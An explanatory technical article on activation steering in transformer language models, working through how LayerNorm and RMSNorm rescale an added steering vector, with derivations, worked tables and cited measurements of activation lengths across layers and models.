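# How normalization layers affect activation steering in language models

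## What activation steering and normalization layers are

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it or changing its prompt. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes each new word from them. To steer the model, someone adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations partway through the computation. Depending on the vector, this can make a chatbot more flattering or turn every conversation towards weddings.

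Almost every part of a modern language model that uses those activations first passes them through a normalization layer, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Designers added these layers to keep training stable, but they also affect steering because they rescale the added vector along with the original activations.

### The residual stream

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Its details have changed, but Raschka points out in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* how similar in structure GPT-2 (2019) still is to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 (2024–2025), so one description largely fits them all. The models discussed here are decoder-only, meaning they process text from left to right and predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

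The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. This vector has 1,600 coordinates in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. It then goes through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, 32 in Llama 3 8B), each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector.

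Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. A sublayer reads from the stream by taking a linear projection of it as input, and writes to it by adding its result. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons cancel information this way.

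After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score, or logit, yᵢ for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of this picture because, they argue, one can merge a normalization layer into the adjacent weights, up to a variable scaling. That is reasonable for the small models they studied. For steering, the omission matters because the scaling depends on the layer's input vector, which steering changes.

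### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two kinds of normalization layer are common. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one, LayerNorm, as a way to shorten training, particularly of recurrent networks. For a vector x with d coordinates it computes the mean and the standard deviation of those coordinates, subtracts the one and divides by the other:

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ  and  σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² )

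LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. The vector g is the gain and b is the bias. The model learns both during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. It computes μ and σ anew for each token at every normalization layer.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and dropped it. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square and applies a gain:

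RMS(x) = √( (1/d) Σ xᵢ² )

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x/RMS(x)

In their experiments RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use it, as Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, note. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm. (Implementations of both add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it cannot be zero. The formulas here omit it.)

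Take the vector x = (9, 1, 3, 3), with every gain set to 1 and every bias to 0.

| Step | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | the mean, 4, leaving (5, −3, −1, −1) | nothing |
| Divide by | the standard deviation, 3 | the root mean square, 5 |
| Result | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) |

Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. In general, either layer produces a vector of length √d before the gain is applied. Multiplying x by ten, to (90, 10, 30, 30), also multiplies the mean, standard deviation and root mean square by ten, so the results in the last row don't change. The output therefore depends on the input's direction but not its length. Ba and colleagues proved this invariance to scale for LayerNorm, and Zhang and Sennrich proved it for RMSNorm.

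The two results point in different directions, but the toy example exaggerates the difference. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, explain that LayerNorm removes the part of x that lies along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), then sets the length of the rest to √d. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the residual stream and the uniform vector. In six models, the average was within about 1.5 degrees of a right angle, so LayerNorm removes almost nothing and does nearly the same thing as RMSNorm. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at about 101 degrees. Much of the first steering work used that model, so those early results may not fully carry over to newer models.

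The layer applies the gain last. With g = (1, 1, 2, 0.5), the RMSNorm result above becomes (1.8, 0.2, 1.2, 0.3). Vu and Nguyen picture the two steps as placing the vector on a sphere and then stretching the sphere into a fixed ellipsoid. The stretching is the same for every input, but it gives some coordinates of the stream more influence than others on the next sublayer.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the stream in Pythia 6.9B has an average length of about 216, with a standard deviation of 25. After the first normalization layer in each block, gain included, the average falls to about 80 and the standard deviation to 1.6. In Llama 3 8B, the average rises from 12 to 29, but the standard deviation still falls, from 3.2 to 0.6.

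### Where a pre-norm model normalizes

Nearly all current models place their normalization layers according to a design called pre-norm. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

u = h + Attn(N₁(h))

h′ = u + MLP(N₂(u))

where N₁ and N₂ are normalization layers, each with its own gain, and h′ is the stream that goes on to the next layer. (Attention also takes in the normalized streams of earlier tokens, which the notation hides.)

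Normalization happens only inside the brackets. Attention receives a normalized copy of h and the MLP a normalized copy of u. The h and u that stand outside the brackets pass on unscaled, and so does a sublayer's output when it joins the sum. After the last layer there is one more normalization, N_f, before the unembedding matrix W:

y = W N_f(h_last)

A pre-norm model with 32 layers has 65 normalization layers. A vector added between layers 16 and 17 can travel down the stream without being rescaled, but the 32 later sublayers and the unembedding each receive it through their own normalization layer, 33 in total.

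The original transformer instead used post-norm, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition: h′ = N(h + f(h)), where f is either sublayer. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, found that post-norm is hard to train because the gradients near the output are large at the start, so the learning rate has to begin very small and increase gradually (warm-up). On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model reached a BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) of about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models can train without warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard.

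Pre-norm does not limit the size of the residual stream. Each layer adds two more vectors to the stream, so it tends to grow with depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes growth that can be exponential over the layers. Some newer models, including Gemma 2, also normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. This is called output normalization, and it affects where in a layer one should steer.

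### Making a steering vector and adding it

The usual recipe starts from examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wanted a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They took multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic answer and one non-sycophantic answer, and wrote out each question twice, once ending in the letter of each answer. They ran both versions through the model and recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

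v = (1/n) Σ [ a(question, behaviour) − a(question, opposite) ] = μ₊ − μ₋

Here a(·) is the recorded activation, n is the number of questions, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations on the two sets. Since the two versions of a question differ only in the last letter, most of what they share (topic, wording, format) cancels out. The remainder should be the behaviour's direction.

Using the vector takes one addition during the model's run, at the layer of choice:

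h ← h + αv

A positive coefficient α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away. Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat a prompt from a user who thought people should eat only dessert, and added the sycophancy vector at layer 13 at every token position after the prompt. The model praised the idea when α was 2, but when α was −2 it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

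The success of activation steering is some evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that approximate, local linearity is enough for steering to work. Steering also needs good examples. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changes only which activations go into the steering vector and gets substantially different steering.

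*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form of the method. Earlier researchers had searched for each steering vector with a separate run of gradient descent. Turner and colleagues instead subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on another, for instance "Hate" from "Love", and called the technique activation addition. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Contrastive activation addition, the method used in the dessert example, uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one to average out noise. Later papers mostly cite it as Rimsky et al., the name its first author used at the time.

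### Perplexity, and why people steer

A steered model may show the behaviour and still write worse. The common check is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

The part in brackets is the cross-entropy, the average surprise per token. If a model gives a probability of one quarter to each token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had picked from four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a rise on ordinary text means the intervention has made the model worse at predicting language.

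Turner and colleagues used perplexity in two ways. They measured how well the steered GPT-2 XL predicted existing sentences, and found that the wedding vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and left it about the same on others. They also measured the perplexity of text that steered models had written, conventionally treating high perplexity there as disfluency. A vector against toxic language lowered toxicity in the model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were smaller in Llama 3, where toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

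Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, give the usual reasons for steering a model instead of prompting or fine-tuning it. A prompt has no setting for the strength of a behaviour, and fine-tuning requires further training and changes the weights. Steering has such a setting, α, and leaves the weights alone. Ostermann and colleagues add that steering is easier to reverse than fine-tuning, since one only has to stop adding the vector. Steering also takes less computation, but the saving is modest at the scale Panickssery and colleagues tested. They needed under five minutes on one GPU to make a vector, and ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat on a thousand examples.

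Steering can also add to the effect of a prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by the developers was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for that behaviour, and 0.93 with both the prompt and the steering vector. But the gain is not reliable, and on the sycophancy questions the vector alone slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60.

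The case for steering as a replacement for prompting is weaker. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), steering methods still struggle to outperform prompts. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and baselines on two Gemma 2 models, scoring the target behaviour and side effects on language quality, capabilities and safety. No steering method produced the target behaviour more strongly than their main prompting baseline without also doing more damage overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the target behaviour and the damage.

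The adjustable strength of steering, α, is both its main attraction and its main difficulty. The vector αv stays in the residual stream, but normalization layers give each later sublayer a copy of the stream divided by a number that depends partly on αv. The question is how this rescaling changes the added vector's effect.

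## Working out what normalization does to an added vector

RMSNorm is the simpler of the two normalization layers, so it makes sense to start there. The root mean square of a vector's coordinates equals the vector's length divided by √d, which means that RMSNorm computes

N(h) = √d · h/‖h‖ = √d ĥ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and ĥ is the unit vector in the same direction. The formula omits the gain, which the layer applies only after the division. One can handle the gain separately by folding it into the next sublayer's weights, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does.

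Steering replaces h with h + αv, and the next sublayer receives N(h + αv). In the examples below, v has length 1, so α is the length of the added vector.

### Small edits

Suppose the added vector, δ = αv, is much shorter than h. One can split it into a part parallel to h and a part perpendicular to h. The parallel part is (ĥ·δ)ĥ, where ĥ·δ is the dot product, and it changes the activation's length by ĥ·δ. The perpendicular part turns the activation and hardly changes its length. To a good approximation, then,

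N(h + δ) ≈ √d (h + δ) / (‖h‖ + ĥ·δ)

Expanding the fraction and dropping terms in δ² leaves

N(h + δ) ≈ N(h) + (√d/‖h‖) (δ − (ĥ·δ)ĥ)

The last term is the change that reaches the next sublayer. It equals δ multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of N's derivatives at h:

J = (√d/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

The bracket, in which I is the identity matrix, removes the part of δ parallel to h. The fraction in front divides the rest by the activation's length. In *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*, Lei (2026) derives the same matrix to explain why models tolerate very low-precision weights. Lei describes RMSNorm as a radial filter because it removes small changes along the activation's direction.

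Projecting out the component along the activation removes little of most edits. A random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has a component of only about 1/64 along any given activation. Similarly, Everett (2026) found in *Transforming Rank* that in feed-forward networks with untrained weights, this projection barely reduced the number of independent directions in which a change could pass through the network.

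The division by length matters more. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average activation lengths at the steered layer of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. The same small edit therefore changes the normalized activation by a proportion about 45 times as large in the Llama model as in the Qwen model.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the edit's relative strength η, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. Lei proves that the error is at most 0.8% of the output's length when η is 0.05, and at most 3.7% when η is 0.1. For a perpendicular edit, the error is exactly √(1 + η²) − 1, which is 0.5% at η = 0.1, 12% at η = 0.5 and 41% at η = 1. The largest coefficients that *Steering grids* scales to those average lengths correspond to an η of about 0.63 in Qwen, 0.52 in Gemma and 0.29 in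 Llama, so the linear formula is too crude for much of the range people use.

The Jacobian also describes only what enters the next sublayer. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work out how an MLP responds to a small change in its input. If the edit is made before the normalization layer, that change is Jδ, not δ. The sublayers can amplify it. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added tiny random vectors to the embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found that attention and the MLPs tend to enlarge these disturbances, while normalization counteracts the growth. In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance was almost exactly proportional to its initial size (the fitted exponent was 0.993, where 1 means proportional). So for very small edits, doubling α doubles the effect even many layers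 later.

### Edits of any size

Since N keeps only the direction of its input, one can describe the exact effect of any edit as a turn. Take a v perpendicular to h. Then h and αv are the two short sides of a right triangle, and h + αv is the long side. The activation turns by an angle θ with

tan θ = α/‖h‖

and the normalized result is

N(h + αv) = √d (cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · v)

The cosine is the amount of the original activation that remains after normalization, and the sine is the amount of v. The values below are for an activation of length 100.

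| Coefficient α | Length of h + αv | Angle turned | Original content left (cos θ) | Amount of v (sin θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.5 | 5.7° | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 111.8 | 26.6° | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 141.4 | 45.0° | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 400 | 412.3 | 76.0° | 0.243 | 0.970 |

Each additional unit of α turns the activation less than the one before. The first 100 units turn it by 45 degrees, and the next 300 add only 31. The rotation per unit falls from 0.57 degrees near α = 0 to 0.03 degrees near α = 400, and the total stays below 90 degrees for any finite α.

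Steering vectors aren't random, so v may not be perpendicular to the activation, as random vectors in high dimensions nearly always are. *Steering grids* offers a rough check. Its steering vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable directions. Adding such a vector with a length of 1,000 made the Qwen model's activations 1.57 times as long. A perpendicular vector would make them 1.55 times as long, based on the average length of about 840 for activations at generated tokens.

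When v is not perpendicular, the result also depends on the concept score, the cosine of the angle between the activation and v. If the score is γ₀ before steering, then afterwards it is

γ = (α + γ₀‖h‖) / √(‖h‖² + 2αγ₀‖h‖ + α²)

Solving for α gives the coefficient that a particular token needs to reach a chosen score:

α = ‖h‖ ( γ √(1 − γ₀²) / √(1 − γ²) − γ₀ )

An activation of length 100 needs a coefficient of 98 to reach a score of 0.7 if its score starts at 0, 76 if its score starts at 0.2, and 116 if its score starts at −0.2. Doubling the activation's length doubles the coefficient needed.

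A single α therefore turns different tokens by different amounts (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*). In the Qwen example, a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 turns an average generated token by 50 degrees, but an average prompt token, which has length 1,577, by only 32 degrees. The difference is much larger at the extremes. Gupta and colleagues measured an average length of 12 and a maximum of 549 in Llama 3 8B, so a coefficient of 12 would turn the average activation by 45 degrees and the longest by about 1 degree.

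At least for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, the information about a concept is in an activation's direction rather than in the length that normalization discards. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven models, using datasets for these concepts and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from an activation. Probes trained on normalized activations did about as well as probes trained on the raw ones, and probes that had only the length did little better than chance.

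### What the added vector crowds out

The column for cos θ in the table is bad news for everything else in the activation. An MLP begins by taking dot products between its input and the rows of a weight matrix. For a row w, this gives

w·N(h + αv) = √d (cos θ · w·ĥ + sin θ · w·v)

If a neuron responds to French text and its weight vector w is perpendicular to the steering vector v, adding αv would not affect it without normalization. With normalization, the neuron receives 71% of its usual input at α = 100 and 24% at α = 400. The layer fixes the total length, so adding more of v shrinks the components perpendicular to it.

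The shrinkage is worse in attention. A head computes how much one token attends to another by multiplying a query from the first token by a key from the second. If steering turns both tokens' vectors by θ, the part of the score that depends on their original content is multiplied by cos² θ, which reduces it to 50% at α = 100 and 6% at α = 400. Some models normalize queries and keys again, which restores their overall length but not the balance between v and the original content.

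The effect on the output is easiest to calculate when the vector is added just before the final normalization, because no sublayers come in between. Suppose the unsteered model gives one token a logit 5 higher than another's, which makes it 148 times as likely, and v adds equally to both logits. At α = 100 the gap falls to 3.5 and the first token is 34 times as likely. At α = 400 the gap is 1.2 and the first token is 3.4 times as likely. For these two tokens, steering has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random.

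*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) reports crowding out with a different cause in video-generation models. Some tokens have massive activations, which are a few coordinates far larger than all the others. These increase the number that RMSNorm or LayerNorm divides by, which shrinks the remaining coordinates. Amplifying the massive activations at selected tokens progressively weakened what the sublayers added to the residual stream, and erasing them strengthened it. This is evidence that crowding out affects a trained network in practice, although video models may tolerate a different amount of it than language models do.

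Aparin and Gaintseva offer a related hypothesis for language models: strong steering at a fixed activation length may leave too little room for the other information a model needs. But in a pre-norm model, every sublayer receives a vector of standard length. Rescaling the stream after adding the steering vector therefore doesn't change the share of the original content that the next sublayer loses. If a longer stream helps, the benefit must come later, when sublayers add their outputs to it.

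### Vectors along the activation and against it

If v points in exactly the same direction as h, adding it changes only the length of h. Then h + αv = (‖h‖ + α)ĥ, which normalizes to √d ĥ for any positive α, so the next sublayer receives the same input as it would without steering.

However, the extra length stays in the stream because, as Jaca and colleagues note, the residual connection carries forward exactly the part that normalization removes. If the next sublayer's output has length 20 and is perpendicular to the stream, it turns a stream of length 100 by 11 degrees, but one of length 150 by only 8. A parallel edit therefore has no immediate effect, but it reduces how much the outputs of later sublayers change the stream's direction.

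This gives another reason to build a steering vector from a difference of means. If the activations at some layer share a large common component, the mean activation on examples of a behaviour points partly in the same direction as any activation it might be added to. Normalization would discard that part. Subtracting the mean activation on examples of the opposite behaviour removes most of it beforehand.

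Adding a v that points exactly against h also has no effect on RMSNorm's output while the coefficient is below ‖h‖. With ‖h‖ = 100, a coefficient of 50 halves the activation's length and a coefficient of 99 reduces it to 1, but RMSNorm restores √d ĥ both times. At 100 the sum is zero, and at 101 it points the other way, so the next sublayer receives −√d ĥ, the opposite of its usual input. In practice, the output passes quickly through zero instead of jumping, because the denominator contains a small constant ε, which *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) includes in its formula for the layer.

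No real steering vector is exactly opposed to an activation, but one that comes close behaves almost as abruptly. Let the angle between v and h be 170 degrees:

| Coefficient α | Length of h + αv | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 10° |
| 90 | 19 | 54° |
| 110 | 21 | 114° |
| 150 | 54 | 151° |

The first 50 units turn the activation by 10 degrees, while the 20 units between 90 and 110 turn it by 60. In general, an activation turns at a rate of ‖h‖ sin φ / ‖h + αv‖² radians per unit of α, where φ is the original angle between h and v, so it turns fastest when h + αv is shortest. Subtracting a concept from a token that expresses it strongly is a milder case of this, and may produce little change over a range of coefficients and then a lot.

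### What gain changes

With the gain g included, the full result for a perpendicular v is

√d (cos θ · g ⊙ ĥ + sin θ · g ⊙ v)

The gain appears in the Jacobian as a diagonal matrix multiplying J from the left, as in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025). Because the gain acts last, it cannot restore the parallel part of an edit or undo the crowding out, so the original content still shrinks by cos θ.

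The gain does change how much v counts relative to that content. With the gain used earlier, g = (1, 1, 2, 0.5), a steering vector along the third coordinate becomes four times as long as one of the same original length along the fourth. Suppose α is large enough to turn the hidden state by 45 degrees before the gain, and the gain doesn't change the length of ĥ. If v and ĥ stay perpendicular, the angle becomes 63 degrees when the gain doubles v and 27 degrees when it halves v.

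Gains in trained models are uneven enough to rotate activations noticeably. Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between activations before and after normalization in Llama 3 8B. It averaged about 20 degrees at the normalization layers before attention and 25 degrees at those before the MLPs. RMSNorm's division doesn't change a vector's direction, so the gain must cause all of this rotation. An angle measured in the residual stream is therefore only a guide to the angle at a sublayer's input, which also depends on that sublayer's own gain.

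A single normalization layer can limit how well a steering vector works. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that they worked much better when inserted just after the normalization layer at the start of layer 25 than when inserted before it. The layer's gain or its division by length could be responsible.

### What LayerNorm's mean subtraction deletes

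Subtracting the mean removes a vector's component along the uniform vector **1** = (1, 1, …, 1). If P is the matrix that does this, P = I − **11**ᵀ/d, then before gain and bias

LayerNorm(h + αv) = √d · P(h + αv) / ‖P(h + αv)‖

The RMSNorm results still hold with Ph in place of h and Pv in place of v. Normalization now removes a small edit's component along **1** as well as its component along the centred activation. A steering vector proportional to **1** would have no effect on any sublayer, at any coefficient.

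In all but one of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, activations have almost no component along **1** to remove. The exception is GPT-2 XL, where the cosine between a typical activation and **1** is about −0.2. Even there, removing the component shortens the activation by only about 2%, so it hardly changes the angle that a given α produces.

Gupta and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm. With either layer, the average angle between the activations and the uniform vector **1** was 90° at every checkpoint, as were the average angles to two arbitrary vectors. The uniform vector seems to be just another direction the models don't use much.

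These measurements concern activations, however, and a steering vector is a difference between activations. In Pythia 6.9B, where activations have an average length of 216, an angle 1.6 degrees away from perpendicular means a component of about 6 along **1**. That is negligible beside 216, but it could be a substantial part of a difference whose length is only 20. Averaging over many pairs should reduce it. It is also easy to check, because the cosine between v and **1** is √d times the mean of v's coordinates, divided by ‖v‖. LayerNorm leaves 98% of the vector's length if the cosine is 0.2, and 80% if it is 0.6.

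### Very large coefficients

The angle calculation covers one normalization layer. A vector added in the middle of a model passes many more, and the sublayers between them respond to it in complicated ways. For very large α the outcome is nevertheless simple. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that as α grows, the logits approach

y → W N_f(v)

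where N_f is the final normalization and W the unembedding matrix. (In their notation the limit is LN(v)Wᵀ.) As α goes to minus infinity, the limit is W N_f(−v). The prompt appears in neither formula.

The proof starts from the residual stream after the last layer. In a pre-norm model nothing rescales the stream itself, so αv arrives there at full length:

h_last = h + αv + R(α)

R(α) is the sum of everything the sublayers after the injection point add. It depends on α because steering changes those sublayers' inputs.

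R(α) stays bounded as α grows. However large α is, each sublayer receives a vector of length √d, apart from the fixed effect of gain and bias. An MLP is a continuous function, so bounded inputs give bounded outputs. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors that are linear functions of normalized activations. The weights add up to 1, so the average cannot be longer than the longest of these vectors, and the linear map that follows can stretch it only by a fixed factor. Since there are finitely many sublayers, the sum of their outputs also has a length of at most some constant C. In models with output normalization, such as OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, the bound follows more directly, because they normalize each sublayer's output before adding it.

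Finally, N_f ignores the length of its input, so for positive α one can divide the input by α:

N_f(h + αv + R(α)) = N_f( v + (h + R(α))/α )

The fraction's length is at most (‖h‖ + C)/α, which goes to zero, leaving N_f(v). Multiplying by W gives the limit. Later layers may be able to cancel a small edit by adding its opposite to the stream, but their outputs are bounded, so they cannot cancel an arbitrarily large one.

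The proposition requires adding a nonzero v at every token position. With LayerNorm, the entries of v must also not all be equal. The argument applies to each position separately, so it also covers steering at only some positions. At an unsteered position, αv arrives only through attention, whose output is bounded, so the prediction there may still depend on the prompt.

The approach to the limit is slow. In the example with ‖h‖ = 100, even ignoring R(α), about a quarter of the original content remains at α = 400, and 1% remains at α = 10,000.

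Still, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found clear signs of the limit when they steered eleven models towards twelve concepts. At α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "horrifying", "terror" and "murderous" for "evil", and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for "math". The words matched the concept more closely when the steering was at middle or late layers. This fits the formula, which passes v directly to the unembedding matrix, because a vector from an early layer may not be in a form that the matrix can turn into relevant words. For some layers and concepts, however, the most likely token over a range of α was a punctuation mark.

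The limit also explains why, as they observed, the model's prediction error on ordinary text levels off at large α instead of continuing to rise. The model eventually makes the same prediction at every position. If someone steers every position and always picks the most likely token, the model will repeat that token indefinitely.

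## Setting the strength so that it means the same everywhere

A coefficient of 20 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the activations are. The angle by which a steering vector turns an activation depends on the ratio of their lengths, and activation length varies with the layer, the token and the model. Someone who has found a good coefficient for one layer or model can't transfer it to another without measuring the lengths in both.

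### How activations grow with depth

In 2023 two researchers found that GPT-2 XL's activations get about 4.5% longer at each layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over those 36 steps, the growth compounds to nearly a factor of five (1.045³⁶).

Growth by a steady percentage is surprising in a pre-norm model. Every sublayer receives a vector of standard length, so if all the sublayers had similar weights, their outputs would be about equally long, and each would lengthen the stream by a smaller percentage than the last. The percentage stays constant in GPT-2 XL because the outputs grow along with the stream, and much of the cause seems to be in the weights. The matrices through which attention writes to the stream get larger with depth, at about the same rate as attention's outputs. When the MLPs were fed random vectors of a fixed size, their outputs still grew at the expected rate between layers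 30 and 43.

They tentatively suggest that training produces such weights because of normalization. To erase something from the stream, a layer has to write the exact opposite at the same size. But the layer receives a normalized copy of the stream, so it has no direct measure of that size. It is easier to write new content slightly larger than the old, which stays in the stream but makes up a smaller share of each normalized copy. At 4.5% a layer, something written at layer 5 has about a fifth of its original relative size by layer 41.

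A steering vector also shrinks relative to the activation unless later layers amplify it. A vector half as long as the activation at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL would be a tenth as long as the activation at layer 41, and the rotation it causes would fall from 27 degrees to 6.

Length did not grow exponentially in every model. It grew faster than that in GPT-2 small and its compressed version, DistilGPT-2, and it fell over part of the network in some models from the research group EleutherAI. The explanation does not easily account for the fall, because a fall requires the cancellation that normalization is supposed to make difficult. The researchers suggested that these models may predict the normalization layer's divisor well enough to cancel some old content.

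Newer families also grow, at quite different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives an average growth per layer of 11% in GPT-2 small, 8% in Gemma 2 2B and 33% in Qwen3 8B. Over the layers it analyses, this adds up to factors of 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) likewise reports an exponential trend in all the models it covers, and starts its explanation from the formula for the length of a sum. If h is the stream and f is what a layer adds, then

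‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·f + ‖f‖²

To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, an output perpendicular to it must be 30% as long as the stream, while a parallel one needs to be only 4.5% as long. The outputs in GPT-2 XL are too short to produce this growth if they were perpendicular, so they must point partly along the stream. This fits what Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* when they compared activations across layers in sixteen models. The activations were more alike than they would be if the layers' outputs were unrelated, largely because those outputs are correlated.

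*LayerRoPE* (2026) suggests another explanation for the growth, that it encodes depth. In Llama 2 7B, the gains of the normalization layers change regularly from layer to layer in both size and angle, and the paper hypothesizes that they provide the network with each layer's position in the stack. It isn't obvious why a network would need this, since every layer already has its own weights. *LayerRoPE* also describes recent designs that keep activation lengths bounded by replacing the plain residual sum with a learned combination, so a model built that way may show little growth.

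Whatever the cause, growth makes a fixed coefficient misleading. Take a model of 32 layers in which the average activation has length 10 at layer 1 and grows by 11% a layer, the rate in GPT-2 small. The steering vector has length 1, is perpendicular to the activations, and goes in with α = 20:

| Layer | Activation length | Relative strength η at α = 20 | Angle turned | α needed for η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
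| 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 63° | 2.5 |
| 11 | 28 | 0.70 | 35° | 7.1 |
| 21 | 81 | 0.25 | 14° | 20 |
| 31 | 229 | 0.09 | 5° | 57 |

With α = 20, the added vector is twice as long as the activation at layer 1, and less than half of the original content remains after normalization. At layer 31, 99.6% remains. Someone who tried α = 20 at every layer could easily conclude that steering breaks the model at early layers and does nothing at late ones, when the strength relative to the activation was different at each layer.

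### Four ways to set the strength

In the formulas below, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and r is the average length of unsteered activations at the layer.

| Method | Steered activation | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | h + αv̂ | the length added |
| Natural length | h + m(μ₊ − μ₋) | the multiple m of the average difference between the examples |
| Fraction of the layer's mean length | h + ηr v̂ | the average relative strength |
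| Fraction of each token's length | h + η‖h‖v̂ | every token's relative strength |

**The raw coefficient** α is the simplest choice and requires no measurement. A larger α is a stronger intervention as long as the model, layer and tokens stay the same, but values of α are not reliably comparable when any of these changes. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used one protocol on two models and needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama but 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. Longer activations in Gemma are a likelier explanation for this gap than the paper's own, which is mainly that its sparse autoencoders supplied vectors of different lengths. The paper's formula divides each vector by its own length, so α is the length added in both models. In *Steering grids*, the average activation was 22 times as long in a Gemma model as in a Llama model.

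*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, shows the effect of matching the ratio instead. Coefficients of 2 in Llama and 60 in Qwen both made the added vector about 14% as long as the average activation, and they had the same kind of effect. The Qwen model ran with its weights compressed to four bits, and its activations at layer 10 had a length of about 430, compared with about 50 in models at 16-bit precision. *Rule vs.Consequence* attributes the greater length to the compression. That would be a large effect for what is essentially rounding, so something else may have contributed. Either way, it is safer to measure lengths in the exact copy of the model that one will steer.

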